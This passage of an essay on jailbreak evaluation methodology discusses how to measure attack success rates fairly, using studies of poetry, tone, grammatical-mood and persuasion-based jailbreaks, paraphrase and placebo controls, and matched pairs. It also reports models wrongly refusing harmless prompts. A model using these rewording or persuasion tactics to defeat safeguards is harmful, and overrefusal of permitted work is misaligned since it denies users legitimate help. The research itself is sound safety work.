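TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose the true rates are 1% for plain prompts and 50% for poems, and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The observed rates will be 2.98% and 51%. The ratio falls from 50 to 17, while the difference falls only from 49 points to 48. qwen3-max's baseline of 2.93% could consist largely of wrongly flagged safe answers, in which case "18 times" is too low. This example assumes that the judge has the same TPR and FPR in both arms. If it is less accurate on answers to poems, the difference will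 be wrong as well.

A ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. Bisconti and colleagues conclude that a small change of style can cut refusal rates "by an order of magnitude", but the share of safe answers fell from about 92% to 57%, a factor of 1.6. Even for deepseek-chat-v3.1, which had the biggest drop, the share fell from 91% to 23%, a factor of about 4. On average, safe and harmful answers both changed by 35 percentage points, but this was a fivefold increase for harmful answers because they were rare to begin with.

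Ratios are most misleading when they are used to compare studies. Bisconti and colleagues compare their fivefold increase with the roughly twofold increase that MLCommons got from purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier benchmark, and infer that poetry has the larger effect. The poetry rate rose from 8.08% to 43.07% and the MLCommons rate from 20.11% to 39.93%, so the two rates under attack are only 3 points apart. Most of the contrast between the ratios comes from the poetry study's lower baseline, which Bisconti and colleagues attribute to more conservative judges. They also warn that the two setups aren't directly comparable. Comparing the differences of 35 and 20 points wouldn't fix this problem, because they depend on the same two baselines.

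Differences can also mislead, because a high baseline leaves less room to rise. The eleven hazard categories tested by Maple and colleagues had baselines between 1.56% and 20.31%, but under attack they ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66%. Violent crime, which had the lowest baseline, rose the most, and sexual content, which had the highest, was the only category to fall. A reader who saw only the differences might think the attacks worked far better on some topics than on others, when it was mostly the baselines that varied.

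For these reasons a paper should always print both rates. The ratio is still useful as a warning about the baseline, since anyone who took 2.93% as the chance of a harmful answer from qwen3-max would have underestimated it by a factor of 19 for requests written as verse.

### Are the base prompts a fair starting point?

Everything so far takes the plain prompts for granted. But the total effect is measured *from* them, so it inherits their faults.

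Some base prompts aren't harmful. The set of 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised for its question about dating apps also includes one about how the subscription model of adult websites works. In categories such as adult content, models "failed" on 80% to 94% of the plain prompts. Of the ten prompts in the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly acceptable. In the original study, jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category, with ASRs above 80%.

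Including harmless prompts in the base set makes an attack look weaker than it is when compared with the baseline. For example, a set of 100 base prompts might contain 20 harmless questions that the model answers in any form and 80 harmful ones, of which it answers 4 in plain form and 40 as poems. On the harmful prompts alone, the ASR rises from 5% to 50%. With the harmless questions included, it rises from 24% to 60%, so the total effect shrinks from 45 points to 36 and the ratio from 10 to 2.5. But the attack's own ASR is 60% instead of 50%, so the attack looks stronger to anyone who reads only that figure.

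Whether a prompt counts as harmful can also depend on the benchmark's rules. Among the rewritten prompts that Galisai and colleagues tested, requests for advice about elections had the highest ASR, 69%. Maple and colleagues left this category and other specialised advice out of their jailbreak benchmark because their standard lets a model answer legal, medical, financial and electoral questions in full as long as it adds a disclaimer, so a jailbreak could at most remove the disclaimer. Galisai and colleagues gave their judges different criteria, and some of the election answers may well have been dangerous.

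Other base prompts have the opposite fault. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that two widely used safety datasets rely so heavily on overtly alarming wording that low ASRs on them overstate how safe models are. Such wording inflates the total effect, which still correctly measures how much the attack gains over the dataset's own wording, though few people may ever use that wording.

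MLCommons uses its plain prompts for two purposes, which favour different kinds of prompt. It explains that a jailbreak tester needs a standard set of prompts that models refuse, since otherwise there would be no safeguard to get past. This favours prompts that any model will recognise as harmful. MLCommons also describes the baseline as the behaviour a naive, non-adversarial user would encounter, which favours prompts that sound like ones real people would write.

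Maple and colleagues tried to avoid both faults in the newer MLCommons benchmark by screening the prompts. They tested about 12,000 candidates on 12 models and kept only those that at least two models answered unsafely, as evidence that the request could lead to real harm. Within each hazard category, they ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had responded safely and gave the top 75 to two reviewers, who chose 24. The reviewers preferred short, direct prompts that would be easy to transform.

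This should remove most of the innocent questions, but it also partly determines the baseline, because prompts chosen because most models handle them safely will have a low ASR. The 11.08% therefore doesn't estimate how often models comply with harmful requests in general, and Maple and colleagues say that their prompts aren't a random sample of each hazard. Preferring short, direct prompts may also widen the contrast with long, indirect attacks.

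The two faults shift the total effect in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. An experimenter can find the innocent prompts by reading the dataset. The effect of blunt wording is harder to detect that way because it depends on how each model reacts to particular words. Neither the poetry study nor the humanities benchmark had an arm with the requests paraphrased in plain language, so neither can show how much of its 35 or 51 points came from changing the benchmark's wording.

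## What does a neutral paraphrase add as a control?

A paraphrase arm would have supplied that missing number, because it shows how often the model complies once the benchmark's own wording is gone.

Almost any rewording changes a model's behaviour a little, so a claim about verse is convincing only if verse has a larger effect than an arbitrary rewording. Suppose the plain cake request succeeds 8% of the time, plain paraphrases of it 14%, and poems 43%. The total effect of the poems is 35 percentage points, but paraphrasing alone produces 6 of them. The remaining 29 points are the paraphrase-adjusted effect, α(τ) − α(π), where π stands for paraphrasing. If paraphrasing makes a model less compliant, the adjusted effect is larger than the total effect.

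Adjusting for a neutral paraphrase addresses one rival explanation, that any departure from the benchmark's wording would have worked about as well. The adjusted effect still doesn't isolate the effect of verse, because a plain paraphrase also lacks the poem's length, imagery and odd vocabulary.

### Which earlier findings survived the comparison?

Yang and colleagues worked out this kind of comparison in detail for claims about bias. Their main control is a paraphrase that changes as much of the text as the edit under test. They first measure the share of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) that the edit changes. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original, with feedback after each attempt, until the paraphrase changes the same share to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, they use the closest paraphrase that changes less than the edit did. In one 58-token question about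 arm pain, swapping the patient's gender changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, from "somewhat" to "fairly".

The neutral paraphrases change as much of the text as the edits they are compared with, because heavier paraphrases have larger effects. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A paraphrase that is too light would therefore make a heavy edit seem to have an effect beyond the amount of text it changes, and one that is too heavy could hide the effect of a light edit.

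Yang and colleagues also tried two simpler references. One adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence before the original prompt, such as a remark that a family member came along to the appointment. The other resamples ten answers to the unchanged prompt.

The simplest way to measure change is the flip rate, but it misses anything short of a different answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer measures that use the model's probabilities. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

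JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the model's probabilities for each possible answer before and after the edit, M is their average, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(k) log[P(k)/M(k)] over the answers k. Each original prompt pᵢ has an edited version pᵢ′ and a paraphrase pᵢ″. If d is the divergence between the answers to two prompts, the quantity of interest is

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″),

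and the test asks whether its average is above zero. In simulations, this approach reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. Divergence has no direction, so Yang and colleagues add a regression when they expect the edit to push answers a particular way.

To check that the method could detect a large effect, researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than under paraphrasing. The researchers then made the patient a year older and asked the same question, and four of the five measures showed no significant effect.

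They applied the method to several datasets that people use to study bias:

| Dataset | Edit under test | Comparison with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, smaller DeepSeek-R1 model | Patient's gender | 14.9% of answers flipped against 14.1%, not significant |
| MedQA, larger DeepSeek-R1 model | Patient's gender | 7.4% against 6.0%, significant |
| MedPerturb | Patient's gender, and hesitant or colourful language | 5 of 120 tests significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model |
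| Q-Pain | Patient's race and gender | 4 of 5 significant group differences came with a significant paraphrase effect |
| DiscrimEval | Age, race and gender in decisions about people | 0 of 14 contrasts significant |
| Bias-in-Bios | Gender in biographies of professors and nurses | Significant |

The Bias-in-Bios result shows that the method can detect a small effect. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of the model answering "professor" by about 0.5, although for one model it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

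The choice of reference mattered most for MedPerturb. Hesitant and colourful language had many significant effects compared with the fixed sentence, but those edits changed far more text than adding one sentence did. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had a significant effect compared with resampling, but only 2 of those 14 did compared with paraphrases. Yang and colleagues caution that the two tests also use different statistics, so the change of reference may not explain the whole difference.

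The null results are weak evidence that an edit and a paraphrase have equal effects, because MedPerturb has only 100 cases and DiscrimEval 70 scenarios. In DiscrimEval, naming a Black person instead of a white one moved the larger Llama model's answers by a full log-odds unit on average, and even that effect couldn't be statistically distinguished from a paraphrase's. The Q-Pain row is weaker still because it pairs two significant effects without testing whether one is larger.

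Two parts of the method also transfer badly to jailbreaks. The matching works well for edits that change a word or two, but for edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases hit their target, and the rest fell short by 27 points on average. A jailbreak that rewrites the prompt as a poem changes nearly every token. The probability-based measures suit questions with a few fixed answers, but a jailbreak asks for free text, often from a company that doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, which leaves the experimenter with only the ASR.

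### Does paraphrasing change attack success rates?

An arm of plainly paraphrased harmful requests does exist. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 requests to five models in their original form and in four rewritten forms, including a paraphrase. These are the shares of requests that drew a harmful answer:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase |
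|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% |
| Mean | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Paraphrasing lowered the ASR for four of the five models. If the models in the poetry study respond the same way, its 35-point effect would barely change when measured against a paraphrase control. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different requests and mostly different models.

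A paraphrase can matter a great deal to an individual request even when, as here, it barely changes the average ASR. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests that drew a safe answer in their original wording drew a harmful one in at least one of the four rewritten forms. Chance doesn't explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, with randomness set to a minimum, none of the 370 requests changed from safe to harmful.

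Other rewordings that look just as innocent have much larger effects. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and had a language model rewrite them in seven other grammatical forms. To use a harmless example, "Give me a recipe for a layer cake" might become "How do I bake a layer cake?" or a conditional sentence about someone who wanted to bake one. They tried each version of each request ten times on 16 openly available models. The conditional was the most successful form for every model, and it raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once by 15 to 71 percentage points.

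The effect persists with one answer per request instead of ten. In that setting, the small model Gemma-2 2B complied with none of the commands, 11 of the present-tense questions and 24 of the conditionals. Klerings and colleagues found that the training data of three open models leaned heavily towards commands, and they suspect that models learn to refuse harmful commands more than harmful content.

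When Zhou and colleagues recast requests as indirect or hypothetical questions, the mean ASR instead fell, from 12.4% to 7.9%. The results could differ because they tested other models, mostly commercial ones, or because their judge counted only operationally useful answers as harmful. Still, changing the type of sentence changed the ASR in both experiments. Only Zhou and colleagues also had a paraphrase arm, and paraphrasing changed the mean ASR by 1.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the indirect questions. A neutral paraphrase of a command should therefore also be a command.

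In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) instead changed the text around the request. They sent 520 harmful requests to seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with and without a standing instruction to be cautious and harmless. When the attack encoded the request, removing the instruction raised the attack success rate from 22% to 31% for Llama 2 and from 8% to 17% for mistral-7b-anthropic. When the attack appended a string of meaningless tokens, removing the instruction lowered mistral-7b-anthropic's rate from 15% to 8%.

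Another change had a bigger effect. When Machado and colleagues removed a line about how the model should begin its answer, the encoding attack's success rate on zephyr-7b-sft-full fell from 96% to zero.

Neither change is a neutral paraphrase, because both tell the model how to behave, so these figures can't stand in for α(π). They are a good reason to keep everything around the request identical when comparing a paraphrase with an attack. They also give a rough idea of the noise, since Llama 2's ASR for the same attack with both instructions present appears as 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2% in different tables, presumably from separate runs. An experimenter who finds that paraphrasing changes ASR by two points should first rule out this kind of variation. Few papers report the statistical tests a reader would need to check this. Machado and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on jailbreaks and safety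 evaluation and found such tests in four.

### Neutralising the attack

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, ran something close to a paraphrase control without planning it as one. They rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, curious, flattering and threatening, and tested them on 16 models. As a defence, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each styled prompt in a neutral tone before the target model saw it. These are some of their results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for prompts that GPT-4.1 had styled:

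| Model | Original | Styled | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 64.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5% | 63.0% | 14.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.5% | 57.5% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 28.5% | 5.5% |
| Mean of all 16 models | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |

The total effect of styling on HarmBench is largest for Llama 3.2 3B, at 57.5 points measured from the original prompts. It falls to 43.5 points when measured from the neutralised prompts, because those succeeded three times as often as the originals. Averaged over the 16 models, the choice of baseline makes almost no difference (25.7 points against 25.1).

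ASR fell after the prompts were neutralised, which Panda and Rai call "causal evidence" that style, rather than incidental paraphrasing, drives much of the effect. GPT-4.1 wrote both the styled and the neutralised prompts, so its rewording can't by itself explain a difference between them.

But the styled column almost certainly doesn't report the average ASR across styles, which is what a reader would assume. Panda and Rai also report each style's ASR separately. On HarmBench these rates range from 2.3% to 13.8% and average 7.4%, so no average of them could be 36.1%. The styled rates in the headline table are also all multiples of half a percentage point, which fits a count out of 200 requests but not one out of 2,200 prompts (eleven versions of each request).

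The most likely explanation is that the table counts a request as a success if *any* of its eleven styled versions worked. Panda and Rai never state this rule, but they describe the increases as showing that "at least one linguistic style" gets past the safeguards.

If so, the headline result compares up to eleven tries with one, and extra tries raise a success rate even when the new wording has no effect. Taken one at a time, eight of the eleven styles had a lower ASR than the original prompts. The most successful style, curiosity, had an ASR only 3.4 points higher than the originals.

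It is unclear whether the neutralised column follows the same rule. If it counts any of eleven neutralised versions, the fall from 36% to 11% is a fair comparison and good evidence that tone matters. If it counts only one version per request, part of the fall comes from having ten fewer tries.

Unlike a paraphrase of the original, a neutralised attack has been rewritten twice, so it keeps any changes in detail from the first rewriting. This is useful because the attack has the same changes, but the experimenter then relies on the second rewriting to remove the style completely and change nothing else.

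The neutral paraphrase clearly removed more on another dataset, JailbreakHub, where the mean ASR was 32.1% for the original prompts and 5.7% for the neutralised ones. That dataset comes from a study of jailbreaks shared in the wild, so some of the originals may already have contained persuasive framing, which GPT-4.1 removed along with the added tone.

A neutral paraphrase of the original prompt never had the style, so no style has to be removed from it. Running both controls would help to explain why neutralised prompts scored 14 points higher than the originals on Llama 3.2 3B. If the paraphrases also reached 21%, rewording would be the likely cause. If they stayed near 7%, leftover style or a change of content would be more plausible.

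### Placebo prompts

Some attacks leave the request unchanged and add text around it. For these attacks, irrelevant text in the same place is closer to a placebo than a neutral paraphrase is. Researchers have tried this in other work on language models, with mixed results.

Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, put relevant French–English word pairs before English test questions to help a small French model they had trained. Scores on three tests seemed to rise by 5 to 9 points. They then added controls. Random word pairs unrelated to the question raised the average score by 2.6 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points from the relevant pairs. Even pairs that matched an English word with itself, and so contained no translation, raised it by 1.6 points.

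The rest of the apparent gain arose because the two arms accidentally used different answer formats, French for the questions with word pairs and English for those without. The model was tiny by current standards, and Wasserman and Beauchemin ran the controls after seeing the first result, but without those controls they would probably have missed the mistake.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, used random text to study why worked examples in a prompt sometimes make a model less accurate. Adding examples shifts the model's internal activity, and one theory was that the size of this shift caused the drop in accuracy. But examples also make a prompt five to eight times longer. Random text of the same length produced 79% of the shift in Llama 3.3 70B and only 14% in Granite 8B, so no standard correction for length would have suited both models. Ovcharov concedes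 that, besides having different content, random text lacks the normal grammar and word frequencies of real examples.

Sometimes the placebo has much less effect than the real treatment. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), a reminder meant to stop models from seeing false correlations changed their internal activity. A generic reminder of about the same length, asking only for a clear and properly formatted answer, had smaller or inconsistent effects. This difference supports the view that the targeted reminder's content matters, and an experiment without a placebo arm could not have shown it.

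For a jailbreak that wraps the request in a story, the placebo could be an equally long story unrelated to the request. A jailbreak that rewrites the request as a poem changes the wording itself, so a paraphrase is the more natural control.

### Building the paraphrases

A safety-trained model may refuse to paraphrase a harmful request. If the experimenter drops the refused prompts from only the paraphrase arm, that arm loses the most blatant requests, and its attack success rate rises for a reason unrelated to wording. Dropping them from every arm keeps the comparison fair but limits the results to requests the model was willing to paraphrase.

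Zhou and colleagues used machine translation to avoid the problem, since it has no safety filter. They translated each request into a distant language and back, accepted the result only if its similarity to the original fell within a set range, and sent failures for manual review. They also wrote all the prompts in advance, so every model received identical text.

The paraphrasing model may also comply but soften the request. Yang and colleagues note that paraphrases that alter the meaning change answers more than pure rewording would, so an edit needs a larger effect to count as significant. When the outcome is attack success rate (ASR), softening can bias the result in either direction. The target model may be more likely to answer a milder request, which raises the control's ASR and shrinks the adjusted effect. Or its answer may be so mild that the judge, comparing it with the base prompt,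 finds no harm, which lowers the control's ASR and inflates the adjusted effect. The experimenter therefore has to check that each paraphrase still asks for the same thing.

The easiest weakness to overlook is that one set of paraphrases is a sample of one. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested several wordings of a harmless request for recommendations of local services. The wording that asked for a list was never refused, but two wordings that asked about advice or trust were refused 64% to 84% of the time when the question was about doctors or nursing homes. An experimenter who used the list wording as the neutral paraphrase would have measured a very different baseline from one who used either of those two.

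Adding more base prompts averages out accidents in the wording of individual prompts, but not the paraphraser's habits, such as turning every command into a question. The experimenter needs several sets of paraphrases, preferably from different methods, to average out those habits.

One set of paraphrases establishes little. If the poems were just another arbitrary rewording, they would have a 1 in K + 1 chance of getting a higher ASR than all K sets of paraphrases. That chance is 50% with one set and 5% with 19. A 30-point lead is stronger evidence than a 1-point lead, but we can't tell how much stronger without knowing how much ASR usually varies between sets of paraphrases.

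*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes a practical way to make several neutral paraphrases. For each of five prompts that give a model a personality, the researchers generated 20 candidates. They required the same number of sentences as the original and a length within 10% of it, and kept ten per prompt. For every paraphrase, they reported an ASR and a score for its similarity to the original, so readers can see the whole spread. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses groups of paraphrases of harmless prompts to find out when a small change of wording makes a model refuse.

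The attack is also worth paraphrasing, because its wording is one choice among many. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that models refused more often when a prompt began by claiming legal authority, for example that the user was a lawyer. To check that the effect didn't depend on one phrasing, the researchers reworded the claim while keeping its length and style. Llama's refusals barely changed, but Apertus went from 34 refusals in 200 requests to 57 for the lawyer claim, and from 29 to 55 for a claim about the supreme court. Both versions still led to many more refusals than no claim at all, so the direction of the effect stayed the same, but its size on Apertus depended heavily on the wording.

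## When should the control match the style, length and vocabulary of the attack?

Unlike a plain paraphrase, a matched control, such as ornate prose about the cake, has the same length, tone and vocabulary as the poem. If the match is perfect, the control and the attack differ in exactly one feature. Linguists call this a minimal pair, as with the words "bat" and "pat", which differ in one sound.

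Minimal pairs are easiest to build from single words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added an alarming word, such as "bomb", to the end of a prompt and a neutral word of the same length, such as "garden", to the end of a copy. Both prompts end in a word that doesn't belong, so any difference in refusals comes from the choice of word. With the ten words that their method ranked as most alarming, one small model refused harmless prompts 37 percentage points more often than it did with neutral words.

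They also edited harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused. Replacing one carefully chosen word with a milder synonym cut refusals by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, while replacing a word with no bearing on refusal changed them by at most 2 points. The irrelevant swap is a matched control for editing itself, and it shows that the size of the effect depends on which word is replaced.

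Whole sentences are harder to match. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes pairs of questions in which one gives a model reason to refuse for lack of knowledge and the other for safety. GPT-4o mini wrote both questions together, keeping the action, object, topic and type of sentence the same. It then revised pairs that contained giveaway words or differed too much in form. The researchers started with 600 candidate pairs and ended with 213 sets of prompts that had the intended effect on models. Because these prompts were chosen for how models respond to them, they no longer represent requests in general.

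### The persuasion experiment

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026) used matched pairs on a much larger scale. It tested whether seven principles of persuasion that work on people also work on language models. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is known for these principles, was one of the researchers.

Every request asked for help making a regulated substance. For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context. They tested every combination of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash), six substances, seven principles and both versions of the prompt. They ran 500 conversations per combination, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

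The models complied in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of the persuasive ones. These rates include partial answers, according to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*. Compliance rose for all seven principles on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The pairs below follow the researchers' published examples:

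| Principle | What the persuasive version changes | Control | Persuasive | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous chemist asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations instead of mentioning past ones | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user wrote out some notes by hand instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | 7 |
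| Scarcity | The data sent with the request include a countdown to a restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | The user adds that students often look into the question | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A sister asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |

The authority pair comes closest to a minimal pair. The chemist and the stranger appear in both versions and only the asker changes, so the two prompts share nearly all their words. The 10-point difference is good evidence that the asker's identity matters, but it doesn't show that *authority* is the reason, because a famous singer might have had the same effect.

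### What the controls did

Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although they all asked for the same six substances and were supposed to contain no persuasion. This 38-point spread is larger than the effect of any persuasion principle. The controls for scarcity and social proof had higher compliance than the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity.

Each rate comes from 9,000 conversations, so chance can't explain a spread this wide. The controls for authority and unity describe almost the same scene, in which an unknown woman approaches a chemistry student, and their rates are similar (25% and 23%). One would expect this if the wording caused the spread.

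Judging by the published example, the commitment control was only the plain question, which makes it an original-prompt control. Its compliance rate was 47%. Against that baseline, most of the persuasion effect disappears. The six persuasive prompts other than commitment averaged 46%, and four of them (authority, liking, reciprocity and unity) had lower compliance than the plain question, by 2 to 21 percentage points.

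The specific effect and the total effect therefore have opposite signs for four of the seven principles. Once a prompt contains a scene with a stranger, replacing the stranger with a sister nearly doubles compliance. But adding the scene seems to have lowered compliance by more than the sister raised it. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a malicious user could use well-known persuasion tactics to raise compliance. That is a claim about the total effect, and their figures support it for commitment, social proof and scarcity but not for the other four principles as they worded them.

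A control can also contain some of the principle being tested. The social-proof control mentions that university courses often discuss the topic, which suggests that asking about it is normal. In the reciprocity pair, the user does the model a favour in both versions, so the 7-point difference measures the effect of extra effort, not of the favour itself. Both pairs probably understate the effect of the principle they test.

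The same problem is easier to see in the pilot study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). Across 28,000 conversations with the older GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%. Some requests concerned restricted substances, and others asked the model to insult the user. The plain request "Call me a jerk" succeeded 19% of the time. In the social-proof control, the user added that the insult was OK and that only 8% of language models had agreed to it in a study, and the model complied 90% of the time. Changing the 8% to 92% raised compliance to 96%.

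Social proof therefore raises compliance by 6 points compared with the matched control and by 77 compared with the plain request. The control's wording accounts for 71 of the 77 points, perhaps because the user gave permission or mentioned a study. The unity control, in which the user complained that few people understood them, instead lowered compliance to 2%. In the published example, the model responded with concern for the user's feelings. Because of that low baseline, the effect of unity appears to be 45 points, compared with 28 when measured from the plain request.

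The increase in compliance was 39 points in the pilot but only 16 in the main study. Meincke and colleagues point out that the pilot used an easier request and a smaller model without a reasoning step. The wording also differed. Two of the researchers told Dolan that newer models resist tactics they detect, so the team had to make its prompts subtler, for example by hiding the time pressure in a long list of routine data. Because the model, request and wording all changed, we can't use the two figures to measure how much more resistant newer models are.

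### An extra turn is part of the treatment

The control and persuasive prompts for commitment differ in more than commitment. The control is a single message, while the persuasive version has a question and its answer before the real request. That answer also gives the model related chemistry to draw on. Any of these differences could explain the 36-point rise, which is about a third of the total rise across the seven principles.

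Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether an extra turn is neutral. The study concerns the reverse tactic, in which someone asks for too much, gets refused and then asks for less. Jordan used 60 questions that each asked for a negative opinion about some class of institution. The models got each question directly, after a harmless factual question that they had answered, or after a larger version that they had refused. These are the compliance rates for four of the nine models:

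| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by about 18 points overall. The first three models in the table are the ones that Meincke and colleagues used. If an extra turn also lowered compliance with requests about chemistry by that much, the 36-point rise from the commitment treatment would understate its effect, and a two-turn control would show a larger one. But opinions about institutions are very different from chemistry, so the persuasion study would need its own two-turn control to test this.

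The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. For Haiku, an earlier refused request lowered compliance by 16 points compared with asking directly, but raised it by 13.5 points compared with asking after a harmless question. Jordan found that switching baselines would change the conclusion for five of the nine models, and chose the direct question. That is the right baseline for testing whether the tactic gets more compliance than asking directly, but isolating the effect of the refusal requires a control that also has an earlier turn.

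Jordan had a fourth arm for this purpose, in which the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. On Opus 5, the unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points, compared with 36.5 for the related one. A little under half of the gain therefore came from the model having already refused something, and the remaining 19.7 points came from the retreat to a smaller version of the same request.

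### Requests from the middle of the range

Meincke and colleagues chose their six substances with a separate test. They grouped regulated substances by type, tested each one without persuasion, and picked one per group that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with.

This makes an experiment more sensitive. Persuasion can't raise a compliance rate of 100%, and modest persuasion may have no visible effect on a request that a model always refuses. But it also means that the expected effect is smaller than 16 points on the requests that models refuse most firmly. Going from 35.3% to 51.3% roughly doubles the odds of compliance. If persuasion doubled the odds for every request, a compliance rate of 1% would rise to only about 2%.

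The 126,000 conversations are repeats of only 252 combinations, so the sample of requests and wordings is also much smaller than that total. Five hundred repeats give a precise rate for one prompt, but we can't learn from them how another wording of the same principle would have done. Meincke and colleagues say that effects varied substantially with the wording, and they warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking of the principles.

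### Taking a poem apart

Changing one feature of a poem is much harder than changing a character in a prompt from a stranger to a sister. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* compares about 1,200 prose requests with poems that a model wrote from them, and the poems are 3.3 times as long on average. To test individual poetic devices, the researchers used 30 of these pairs and one target model, Qwen3-14B. They removed one device at a time from poems that had drawn harmful answers, and added each device to prose requests that the model had refused.

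Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 harmful answers into refusals, and adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. To make the prose rhyme, the researchers had to replace words that models tend to refuse with milder ones, and they concluded that the new words, not the rhyme, caused all seven harmful answers. Without a closer look at the texts, the results would have seemed to be evidence that rhyme weakens safeguards.

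They then tested vocabulary directly. Adding the prose's harmful terms to the poems and removing them from the prose changed whether the model answered safely, but substituting moderately neutral terms did not. The neutral substitution controls for the effect of editing, as the irrelevant synonyms do in *Which Words a Model Fears*, and supports the view that particular words matter.

With 7 successes in 30 pairs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 41%. On average, changing a device altered about 16% of the safety labels. Zhou and colleagues found that four ordinary rewordings together turned 5% to 13% of safe outcomes into harmful ones, which isn't far below 16%. Some of the label changes may therefore have little to do with the device.

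The milder vocabulary was also part of the treatment, because the instructions for writing the poems told the model to mask the original request. A poet without those instructions might have kept more of the original words.

### Crossing style with content

A minimal pair tests one feature in one setting. A factorial design varies two or more features and tests every combination, which shows whether the effect of one depends on the others.

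Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, used one to study how bad examples in a prompt can spoil a model's answers to unrelated questions. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of advice on finance or extreme sports, followed by a question about something else. The advice was either reckless or sensible. The prompt either presented it neutrally or told the model to continue in the same manner. These are the rates of misaligned answers, meaning answers that show bad values or give harmful advice:

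| Advice | Framing | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Neutral | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Reckless | Continue | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Sensible | Neutral | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sensible | Continue | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The quantity of interest is the interaction, the effect of the framing on reckless advice minus its effect on sensible advice. If Y is the rate of misaligned answers, then

interaction = [Y(reckless, continue) − Y(reckless, neutral)] − [Y(sensible, continue) − Y(sensible, neutral)].

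This is 54.3 points for finance and 52.9 for sports. Neither reckless advice nor the instruction to continue had much effect without the other. An experiment that tested only the reckless advice would have found nearly the same effect of framing, but it couldn't have ruled out that the instruction makes answers worse regardless of the advice.

In an earlier version, the sensible texts had only about half as many words as the reckless ones, so Liu and colleagues rewrote each to within two words of its partner and reran the test, which gave the results above. They admit that ordinary obedience would produce the same pattern, since an obedient model would continue whichever kind of advice it was given. A related effect, of presenting the advice as examples rather than as documents, was also absent in several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

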